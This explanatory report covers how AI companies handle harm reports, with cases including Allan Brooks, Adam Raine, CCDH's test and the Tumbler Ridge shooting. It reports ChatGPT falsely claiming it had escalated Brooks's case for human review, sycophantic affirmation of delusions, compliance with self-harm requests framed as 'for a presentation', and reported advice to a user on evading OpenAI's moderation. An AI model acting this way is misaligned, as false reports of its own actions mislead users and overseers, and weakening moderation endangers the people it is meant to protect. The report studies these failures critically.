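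### Changing the model without a complaint

In 2026 Anthropic moved from measuring this kind of behaviour to changing it. It sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. It then used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree and hold its position when challenged. According to the results Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

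Anthropic prepared training data on relationship guidance for its next models, and found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area. Opus 4.7 also behaved better in other areas. Anthropic had found a fault, changed the model and measured the result without waiting for users to object. But it measured only Claude's behaviour, using its own classifier. To learn whether users now make better decisions, Anthropic would have to ask them, and Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomised trials for this.

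## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: complaints and warning signs that led to no action

Few people in the Claude study would have thought to report anything. But Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father and small-business owner in Toronto, wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, described the harm in detail and offered to send the evidence.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours during a crisis of around three weeks in 2025. If both figures are right, he averaged about 14 hours a day. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He had no history of mental illness, and he looked for reassurance that he wasn't being fooled. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty times that ChatGPT told him the discovery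 was real. He went without food and sleep and emailed officials across North America to warn them of the danger. He broke free with the help of Google's Gemini, a competing chatbot.

### ChatGPT's false assurances

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints a long extract that begins when Brooks realised what had happened and wanted OpenAI to protect other users.

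Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would take it seriously. When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said his words of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

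ChatGPT could not trigger a human review. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that it also couldn't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found ChatGPT's assurances that it could trigger a review so convincing that he asked the company whether it had gained that ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

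Having no report button would have done less damage than ChatGPT's false assurances, because Brooks would have known that he hadn't reported anything. A more trusting user would have stopped after the first assurance, and OpenAI would have received no complaint. Adler mentions another man who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

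Brooks first complained to ChatGPT itself, which was a natural step. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, gave 13 eBay customers imaginary problems with AI features and watched how they tried to report them. When the problem seemed serious, some expected or wanted to tell the chatbot. A company can therefore expect some of its most important complaints to arrive in the chat window. It could cheaply train the model to tell users that it can't file reports and to link to a form. It could also build a real reporting tool for the model to use, but it would then need staff to read the reports.

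### The replies from support

Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team. He wrote that the experience had severely affected him psychologically and that other people might be harmed before they got away. He said ChatGPT had put the fate of the world in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency about security flaws.

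An automated screener was the first to answer Brooks's email to OpenAI. After some back and forth, he got a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him. Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email, wrote that this was "a serious report of psychological harm", and asked for immediate escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI then sent a generic message about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up, which encouraged him to press thumbs-down on any response that was incorrect or otherwise problematic.

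Brooks's report was unusually easy to triage because he had named the harm, offered full transcripts and identified the right departments. Support probably matched his first message to a common question about ChatGPT's personality and sent the standard answer. The advice to use thumbs-down was worse than unhelpful, because it directed him to the channel that could convey the least detail about a dangerous failure.

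The number of such messages is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose one in a thousand of the roughly 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week wrote to support about it. At ten minutes each, two or three full-time staff could read all 560 messages. Someone who writes in to describe their own delusions has also already identified the problem, which is most of the reviewer's work. It would be enough to start with a rule that support agents must pass reports of psychological harm to a safety team and can't close them alone. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Adler advised staffing support with people trained to handle experiences like Brooks's.

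Brooks saw only the replies, so someone may have passed his messages on without telling him. OpenAI's response doesn't make clear whether anyone did. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress, including by directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions. These changes all concern the model, and the statement didn't mention the support team or what happened to Brooks's report.

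### What OpenAI's own classifiers could detect

OpenAI should not have needed the complaint to detect the problem, because earlier in 2025 it had developed classifiers for emotional behaviour in chats and published them as part of its research with MIT. Adler ran these classifiers on Brooks's transcript. Landymore reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

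Adler ran the classifiers months after the event. His results show that OpenAI could have detected the behaviour, but not whether anyone was running the classifiers at the time. He was careful about this in his post, writing that the signs were there "if someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built". He went further when speaking to Nolan, describing the signal as disconnected from the rest of the safety loop. OpenAI was not yet searching chats for distress in May, so it more likely had no signal than ignored one, though Adler's description could be taken to mean the latter.

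The percentages would be more informative with a baseline from ordinary chats. Suppose the classifier finds unwavering agreement in 30% of ChatGPT's messages in those chats. It would flag about 15 of every 50 messages, give or take about three, compared with more than 42 at Brooks's rate, so his conversation would stand out within a day. But if the ordinary rate was 80%, the classifier could hardly have distinguished his conversation from others. OpenAI would then have learned that ChatGPT was agreeing with nearly everyone, which it also needed to know that spring.

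Before using these scores to decide which conversations a person should read, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers on a random sample of chats and see how many scored as high as Brooks's.

### The moderation scores in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents make a graver allegation, that OpenAI's detector was working and the company did nothing with the results. Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

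According to a passage from Adam's parents' complaint quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Fortune (2025) also gives the figure of 377, and reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

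The 23 high-scoring flags are a stronger reason to review the account than the total of 377. More than half of the 377 scored no higher than 50%, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate every such flag. If a score of 90% means that nine in ten such messages are genuine, about 21 of the 23 were. Any single score could be wrong, but an account with so many high ones deserves review. A system that scores each message separately, without keeping earlier scores, would not detect how many an account had accumulated.

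Adam's parents also claim, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that OpenAI's Moderation API scored his final photograph, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk. A system that relied on that image alone would have failed however well OpenAI had connected it to a reviewer, but one that considered the previous months might have detected the risk.

It is unclear when the messages were scored. The family's lawyers allege that the tracking happened in real time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have scored the messages afterwards, as Adler did with Brooks's. The Times found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, but the family's version could still be true, because software can score every message without any employee looking at the scores. In that case, the only failure would be in routing the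 scores to people who could act. OpenAI's internal records could show when the messages were scored.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reports an allegation that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged them for human review with the same technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

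OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

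These points bear on what caused his death, which a court may have to decide, but they do little to answer the allegation about the scores. If ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of danger that many times, which makes it more important to know whether anyone at OpenAI ever heard about it. Cutting off the conversation might have been the wrong response, since it can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, but a trained reviewer would have had other choices.

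In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents families, announced three more such lawsuits against OpenAI, at least one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Twenty reports and one reply

Brooks had used a general support address. OpenAI also has an online form for reporting harmful content, and it directs users in the European Union to that form. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT on 16 September, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. ChatGPT sometimes hesitated, but complied when the researchers said the material was for a presentation. Its responses included fictional suicide notes and a plan for eating about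 500 calories a day.

The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one at a time, under the category for violence and self-harm. They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, after seven days. The reply did not identify which report it concerned, address the harmful content or offer any next step.

CCDH concludes that OpenAI "fails to act", but it measured only replies. Staff could have read all 20 reports and passed them to the people who train the model, but replied only once. All the reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so a sensible triage team might well have merged them, and the single reply may have covered them all. The overlap also makes the test closer to one or two trials than to 20. Even if the 20 reports had been independent, one reply would be consistent with a true reply rate of anywhere from about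 0.1% to 25%.

CCDH could have tested whether its reports had any effect by giving ChatGPT the same prompts again some weeks later, along with similar prompts it had never reported. If only the answers to the reported prompts had improved, the reports were probably the cause. If both sets had improved, the cause could have been a general update. If neither had, OpenAI had probably either not acted on the reports or failed to fix the problem. Whether OpenAI replied is poor evidence of whether it acted, since Brooks received several replies to complaints that led to no action.

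The girl did not exist, but as far as OpenAI could tell, a 13-year-old had been reading a suicide note written in her name and had asked for help with the problem 20 times. Repairing the model would not have let the company find out whether she was safe, so someone with the authority to contact users should have replied within hours, whatever the team responsible for the model decided.

### Complaints about AI companions

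Users of companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, have more reason to report harm, but their reports are sometimes received worse. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users in November 2025. A few had tried to report harmful experiences and said they were deflected, blamed or ignored.

One user had been relying on conversations with a companion on the app Nomi to process emotions, but the companion began to sexualise those conversations. The user tried fixes suggested on forums, couldn't stop the behaviour and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The user said that when people raised such problems in company forums, a lead developer would suggest that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and critical posts disappeared. Another participant got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator,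 who suggested that the participant had probably tried to break the app's rules. A third left Nomi because its developers became confrontational when people posted legitimate problems.

Developers have good reason to ask what a user typed, because these apps adapt to the people who use them. But asking it as an accusation discourages further reports, and deleting posts destroys the evidence that several people have had the same problem.

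Some complaints are about safety measures. A participant who had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI said that ChatGPT's tone changed abruptly when it moved them into a safety mode, which felt like punishment for having a feeling. More than a month later, OpenAI had not answered the complaint. A company that reads only reports of dangerous answers would miss this kind of harm, and could make it more common by responding to those reports with stricter filters.

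Eom and colleagues did not check the participants' accounts against the companies' records. They recruited only from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, which probably attract people attached to the product and leave out those who quit after a bad experience. The interviews are good evidence of how a dismissal feels and what form it takes, but they can't show how common it is.

In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion services to explain how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. That may help explain why Nomi's developers were arguing with users themselves. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to help, and Chub AI did not check for such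 mentions.

The regulator also asked how many reports each service had received worldwide that it confirmed as breaches of its own terms.

| Service | Self-harm | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 642 | 3,164 | 1,527 |
| Chai | 28 | 504 | 8 |
| Nomi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chub AI | Not covered by its terms | Not covered by its terms | 47, all from recognised expert organisations |

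These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the services by safety. Chub AI had no rule against self-harm content, so it could not confirm a report of it as a breach. Nomi had nobody whose main job was to confirm reports. Popularity explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all. In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai. Character.AI confirmed about six times as many reports of pornography as Chai, roughly in line with that ratio, but 23 times as many reports of self-harm. Its users may have talked about self-harm more, or Chai may have made such reports harder to submit or been slower to confirm them. This comparison is rough because the survey covers only Australian children, while the reports are global.

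After eSafety's intervention, Chai told the regulator about upgrades to its reporting system and began redirecting some harmful prompts. Nomi described better detection of self-harm material, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Some of the changes the companies described were still plans. Even so, one regulator with the power to demand answers seems to have achieved more than the users who complained in the forums.

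### What a better form would look like

Many products make it hard to report harm. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The existing forms always offered categories for poor quality, such as irrelevance or inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content. Some hid those categories in a submenu or put them in a separate reporting process that users might never find. Most gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback or who would see it.

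In the tests with eBay customers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons worked well for unhelpful answers. When the problem was more serious, some people ignored the buttons because they saw them as a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report it. The wording of categories also caused trouble, as participants mostly understood "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment or bullying.

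Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs as the main way to give feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases. The form should offer six to eight plainly worded categories, let users choose more than one, and include a good-sized box for details. If possible, it should also link to customer support so that people can escalate a problem and get a reply. Companies should generally drop or reword categories that few people choose, but keep the ones for harm even if people rarely use them. A designer who judged categories only by how often people chose them would soon remove the one that Brooks needed.

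This advice comes from research on online shopping. eBay funded the work, employs two of the researchers and edited the paper to protect confidential information, though outside researchers ran the user tests. The participants were 36 to 70 years old and responded to imagined problems. None was in crisis, and someone whose chatbot has praised them for three weeks may not think to choose a category such as "Inappropriate or harmful". A chatbot company should test more direct wording, such as "This conversation has harmed me or someone I know", with people who have had that experience and with their families.

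Frik and colleagues also suggest thanking users and reassuring them that the company will take their feedback seriously, even if it is unlikely to reply individually. That is reasonable when someone reports a bad product description on eBay, but ChatGPT gave Brooks almost the same assurance, and he had no way to check it. For reports of serious harm, a company could instead send a reference number, name the team that has the report and give a date by which it will decide what to do. If that date passed without a decision, the user would know something had gone wrong and could complain again or go to a regulator.

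## The Tumbler Ridge account: flagged, reviewed and not referred to police

Allan Brooks's complaint may never have got past the support desk, but in June 2025 a different warning reached senior people at OpenAI. An automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and they had to decide whether to call the police. The employees who discussed it disagreed about what to do. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

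On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia counts eight people killed and 27 wounded.

### What OpenAI confirms and what others say

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The Wall Street Journal made the staff debate public, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* is based on the Journal's report. Survivors and victims' families have since made further claims in court, which Bond (2026) describes in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

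| Step | OpenAI confirms | The press reports | Plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An automated system detected the account | The user had described gun violence over several days in June 2025 | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | People assessed whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to police | About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
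| Decision | The account did not meet the threshold for referral, and OpenAI banned it | Management decided against contacting police | The global affairs team overruled the investigators, and Sam Altman approved |
| Second account | OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public | Nothing from staff | OpenAI failed to act on it |

The first two versions are compatible. O'Leary mentioned no disagreement, but a dozen people who are asked whether to call the police about a stranger could easily disagree. The press reports and the plaintiffs' complaints differ more. The press reported that *some* employees wanted to call the police, which suggests that colleagues were split. The plaintiffs allege that the investigations team had reached a professional judgement and that executives overturned it.

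### Who made the decision

Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane. In one of them, a teacher at the school claims that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The teacher makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the teacher believes it but does not know it firsthand.

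Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors play any part.

The denial deserves some weight because it is specific and a court could check it against OpenAI's emails. But Kwon's reported remarks don't establish who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. British Columbia has also sued. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province claims Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and that it cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The complaint therefore can't be counted as separate confirmation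 of the newspaper's evidence.

Lehane's role matters a great deal to the lawsuits but less to the design of the feedback loop. If the press reports are right, the people who wanted to call the police did not make the final decision, regardless of who overruled them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's human reviewers can bring in the police when there is an immediate risk of serious harm, but in this case some employees had to ask senior managers to do it.

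### What "credible and imminent" meant

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A company spokeswoman gave the Wall Street Journal a slightly different test, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Someone can be dangerous without having typed out a plan. A reviewer checking for planning would look for a target, a weapon and a date, while one checking for risk could also consider the user's state of mind or how their messages had changed over several days.

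Some of the employees apparently thought the account did meet the test. The Next Web (2026) reports that they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", and that leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". If the two groups had different tests in mind, clearer written criteria would fix the problem. If they applied the same test and reached different conclusions, the remedy is another opinion from a professional threat assessor.

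OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible. According to O'Leary, the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before the letter. It changed the criteria because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to police under the new protocol.

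That statement implies that the old criteria were too strict. This explanation is also more comfortable for OpenAI, because it doesn't require anyone to have misjudged the case.

OpenAI's rule still uses the word "imminent". *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company will notify police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the attack came almost eight months after the ban, so a manager who took "imminent" to mean within days or weeks could have correctly judged in June that no attack was imminent. If the new rule covers the June account, OpenAI must be reading the word more loosely, but neither the letter nor the April post gives a time limit. Reviewers need to know how soon the harm must be expected.

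If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months before the letter, it did so before the shooting. OpenAI says this user's case would have met the new criteria, but the case was already closed and apparently nobody looked at it again. A company that lowers a threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just below the old one. This would take far less work than searching for new cases, because people have already read the conversations and the company knows which accounts they came from.

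Solomon later said that Altman had agreed to apply OpenAI's new standards to previously flagged cases and report any that met them to the RCMP, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. When BetaKit asked OpenAI, a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

### If the safety staff had decided

Under the current process described in OpenAI's April post, automated systems flag an account, and a trained person reads the conversation in context and decides whether to dismiss it, act on a rule violation or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm then get a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and outside experts help with the difficult ones. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no similar appeal for a reviewer who disagrees with a decision not to call the police.

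OpenAI may have such a route but not have described it. If it had none, an employee who disagreed with the decision in June 2025 had few good options. Calling the RCMP on their own would have meant disclosing a customer's private conversations without permission, and California had not yet passed SB 53, which protects some AI company staff who warn of serious dangers.

If the complaints are right that the investigations team recommended a referral, letting that team decide would have led to a call to the police. If only some of the dozen employees wanted a referral, the result would have depended on how many had to agree. Suppose three reviewers independently judge each borderline case, and each would refer 60% of the dangerous users and 20% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results.

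| Rule | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can refer | 94% | 49% |
| Two of the three must agree | 65% | 10% |

Colleagues who discuss a case do not judge it independently, so the real gap between the rules would be smaller. Still, "let the safety staff decide" could mean referring half of the harmless borderline users to the police, or a tenth of them.

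Safety staff may also lean towards referral, because a missed attack is catastrophic and widely reported, while few people hear about a pointless police visit. One compromise would be to follow the investigators' recommendation unless a named executive overrules it within a day and writes down why. Any reviewer who still disagreed could ask one of the outside experts to review the case again. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June 2025, there would be less in dispute now between its executives and the plaintiffs.

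Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given the RCMP almost eight months' notice. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) describes complaints from April in which the plaintiffs say that police had already dealt with the shooter. The conversations might have changed how officers saw the shooter, or officers might have filed them without acting.

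### The ban and the second account

OpenAI has a system for finding people who return after a ban, but it missed this user's second account. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the account after the shooter's name became public and then gave it to the police. OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes seven complaints filed in April, in which the plaintiffs fault the company for not acting when she kept using ChatGPT through the second account.

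A ban without a referral can make a dangerous person harder to monitor. The ban tells the user that the company has noticed them, and the conversations that worried the reviewers stay with the closed account. If the user opens a new account and the company doesn't link it to the old one, its systems assess new messages without that history.

OpenAI might have found the second account from its content alone. In a court filing of 7 December, covered in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The published figures don't separate the two accounts, but OpenAI also described how she reacted to updates released in autumn 2025, after the ban, so it must be relying partly on the second account.

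OpenAI presents these numbers as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well, but they also mean that a human reviewer had many possible reasons to look at the account. The same was true of ChatGPT's repeated advice to Adam Raine to seek help. Bot Mutiny also cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. If so, ChatGPT was weakening the detection meant to catch its misuse.

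According to OpenAI, she disliked the autumn updates, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90%. The company treats this as a success for its safeguards. For public safety the result is mixed, because a user who moves to a competitor leaves the one company that knows about the danger. A police referral doesn't have this weakness because it concerns the person rather than the account.

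O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. To reliably recognise a banned user who has a new email address, though, a company may need to know more about the identity or devices of everyone who signs up.

### The objection to wider police reporting

Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, is also concerned about privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that in hindsight a report to police would have been better than a ban alone. But he opposes requiring companies to monitor what users say and report suspicious behaviour at a lower threshold.

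Geist points out that most proposals to regulate chatbots deal with what the chatbot produces, such as bad medical advice or encouragement to self-harm, while a duty to report users would cover what people write in private. He thinks this duty would be hard to confine to chatbots, because the same reasoning would apply to the emails, text messages and documents that technology companies hold. A low threshold for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse". He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

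Geist told BetaKit that he saw little difference between a chatbot conversation and an email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. A chatbot replies to messages and may encourage the user, while an email service only delivers them. The chatbot company therefore has more responsibility for what happens in the conversation, although the user's messages are no less private.

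Geist's objection is strongest against new scanning. It is weaker in the June case, where OpenAI had already scanned the conversations and its staff were discussing them. Referring this user to the police would have been a serious step, but it would not have required the company to watch anyone else more closely. A legal duty might lead to closer monitoring, though, if a company could be penalized for missing a threat it should have noticed.

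His alternative is to require companies to publish their safety policies, including the standard for taking a case beyond a flag or a ban, and to report each year how many disclosures they made to governments and police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could work out uniform requirements. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants to go further. Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) quotes his call for a national threshold at which every AI company must report planned violence, with consequences for those that don't.

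Both positions allow for a common standard, but they differ on how low it should be and whether to punish companies for failing to meet it. If the law punished companies only for cases they failed to refer, they would have a strong incentive to refer doubtful ones, because users and the police would bear the consequences of mistaken referrals.

### Weighing missed attacks against needless referrals

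A simple model shows what the right threshold depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack someone, *q* the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, *H* the harm the attack would do, and *C* the harm of referring someone who was never going to attack. A referral does more good than harm when:

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral, and that a referral would prevent one attack in ten. The company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1%. At that threshold, 99 in 100 people would be harmless. If a referral would prevent only one attack in 100, the threshold rises to about 9%.

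The number of referrals affects *q*. An RCMP unit that receives a few dozen reports a year can look into all of them properly. If it receives 10,000, it will skim them, and the real threats will get less attention. A threshold that looks right for one case can therefore be too low once every company applies it to every user.

The harm of a mistaken referral also depends on how police respond. A phone call from an officer trained in mental health is unpleasant, but sending armed police to the door of someone in crisis can be fatal. One ChatGPT user with delusions died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Users who expect ChatGPT to report them may also stop confiding violent thoughts to it, so that neither the chatbot nor anyone else can steer them towards help.

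Imminence does not appear in the formula. A danger that is months away gives police and doctors more time to act, which raises *q*, but it also gives the person more time to change their mind, which lowers *p*. The best argument for requiring imminence is that it protects privacy by limiting disclosure to emergencies, when waiting for more evidence would be too dangerous. That argument is weaker when the company is about to ban the user, because the ban removes its best chance of seeing more evidence.

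These considerations favour a lower threshold for referral than OpenAI used in June 2025, but only for the few cases that trained reviewers have read and found alarming. They do not support referring everything a classifier flags to the police, because such events are so rare that nearly all flags would be false. OpenAI's revised criteria seem to move roughly in this direction, but its letter and April post don't give the number of referrals, so outsiders can't tell how far.

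Geist's annual figures would help, but OpenAI can't judge whether its threshold is right from a count of referrals alone. Police would also have to tell the company, at least in aggregate, how many referrals led them to a real danger and how many frightened someone harmless. Without those results, OpenAI could keep revising its criteria without learning whether they have improved.

Companies would also benefit from more options between banning a user and calling the police. The judge in the American lawsuits has noted that the shooter identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. In autumn 2025, after the ban, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when its system and reviewers see possible signs that a teenager is in acute distress. They work only if the family has linked its accounts. A referral to a youth mental health service would not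 require linked accounts, but someone would have to set up a service willing to take referrals from a company.

### Promises and a bill in Canada

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting in Ottawa where ministers complained that OpenAI had brought no plan. Besides the changes to referral and detection, it promised direct contacts with Canadian police and local helplines for users in distress. Solomon replied the next day that the letter lacked a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

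Solomon then spoke to Altman. Solomon said Altman agreed to a contact point with the RCMP and to consider involving Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in high-risk Canadian cases. He said OpenAI would also write a report on its systems for finding dangerous users and repeat offenders, which he planned to send to the Canadian AI Safety Institute for advice. BetaKit noted that much of this closely resembled commitments already in the letter. The outside review was new, but it covers detection, which had worked in June 2025.

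In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill. *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the bill would create a new regulator. *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and would need crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

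Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the people looking at safety systems are still the same people who make money from the product. A regulator could change that if it could inspect decisions not to refer accounts to police, which outsiders would otherwise hear about only after an attack.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a public letter for not alerting police. Days later, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, accusing them of failing to warn police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The 30 complaints filed in September came from students, teachers and a principal who were at the school. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports the premier's claim that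 these complaints resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation.

OpenAI responded by asking the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that any legal action should take place in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 21 September British Columbia itself sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The province wants damages towards the costs of the attack, which include a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the court granted the order, a judge would set part of the referral process that OpenAI has so far designed itself.

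On 7 December OpenAI again asked for dismissal, this time arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said it was not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". Its own revised criteria allow a referral even when the user has named no target, but the policy is voluntary and OpenAI can withdraw it at any time. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, only legislation could require the company to keep the new threshold.

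On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in full. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons, and ordered the documents to be released on 8 December. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation as a reason to seal them, but the judge noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The two sides still have to negotiate over the complete logs.

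People who read the conversations now will know what happened later, and will probably find the danger more obvious than it was in June 2025. A fairer test would be to mix them with conversations from other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence at about the same time, remove the names, and ask independent threat assessors which accounts they would have referred to police. If the assessors picked this account and few others, OpenAI had good evidence and made a bad decision. If they picked dozens, or missed this one, the case for blaming individual executives would be weaker, and the case for better criteria would need evidence beyond this account.

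## A hospital's AI note-taker: turning individual reports into evidence

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had to judge a single alarming account. Most reports about AI products are much less dramatic and become useful only when someone combines them. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a note drafted by AI will usually correct it and see the next patient. If forty doctors find wrong doses, the tool probably has a fault that its maker could fix.

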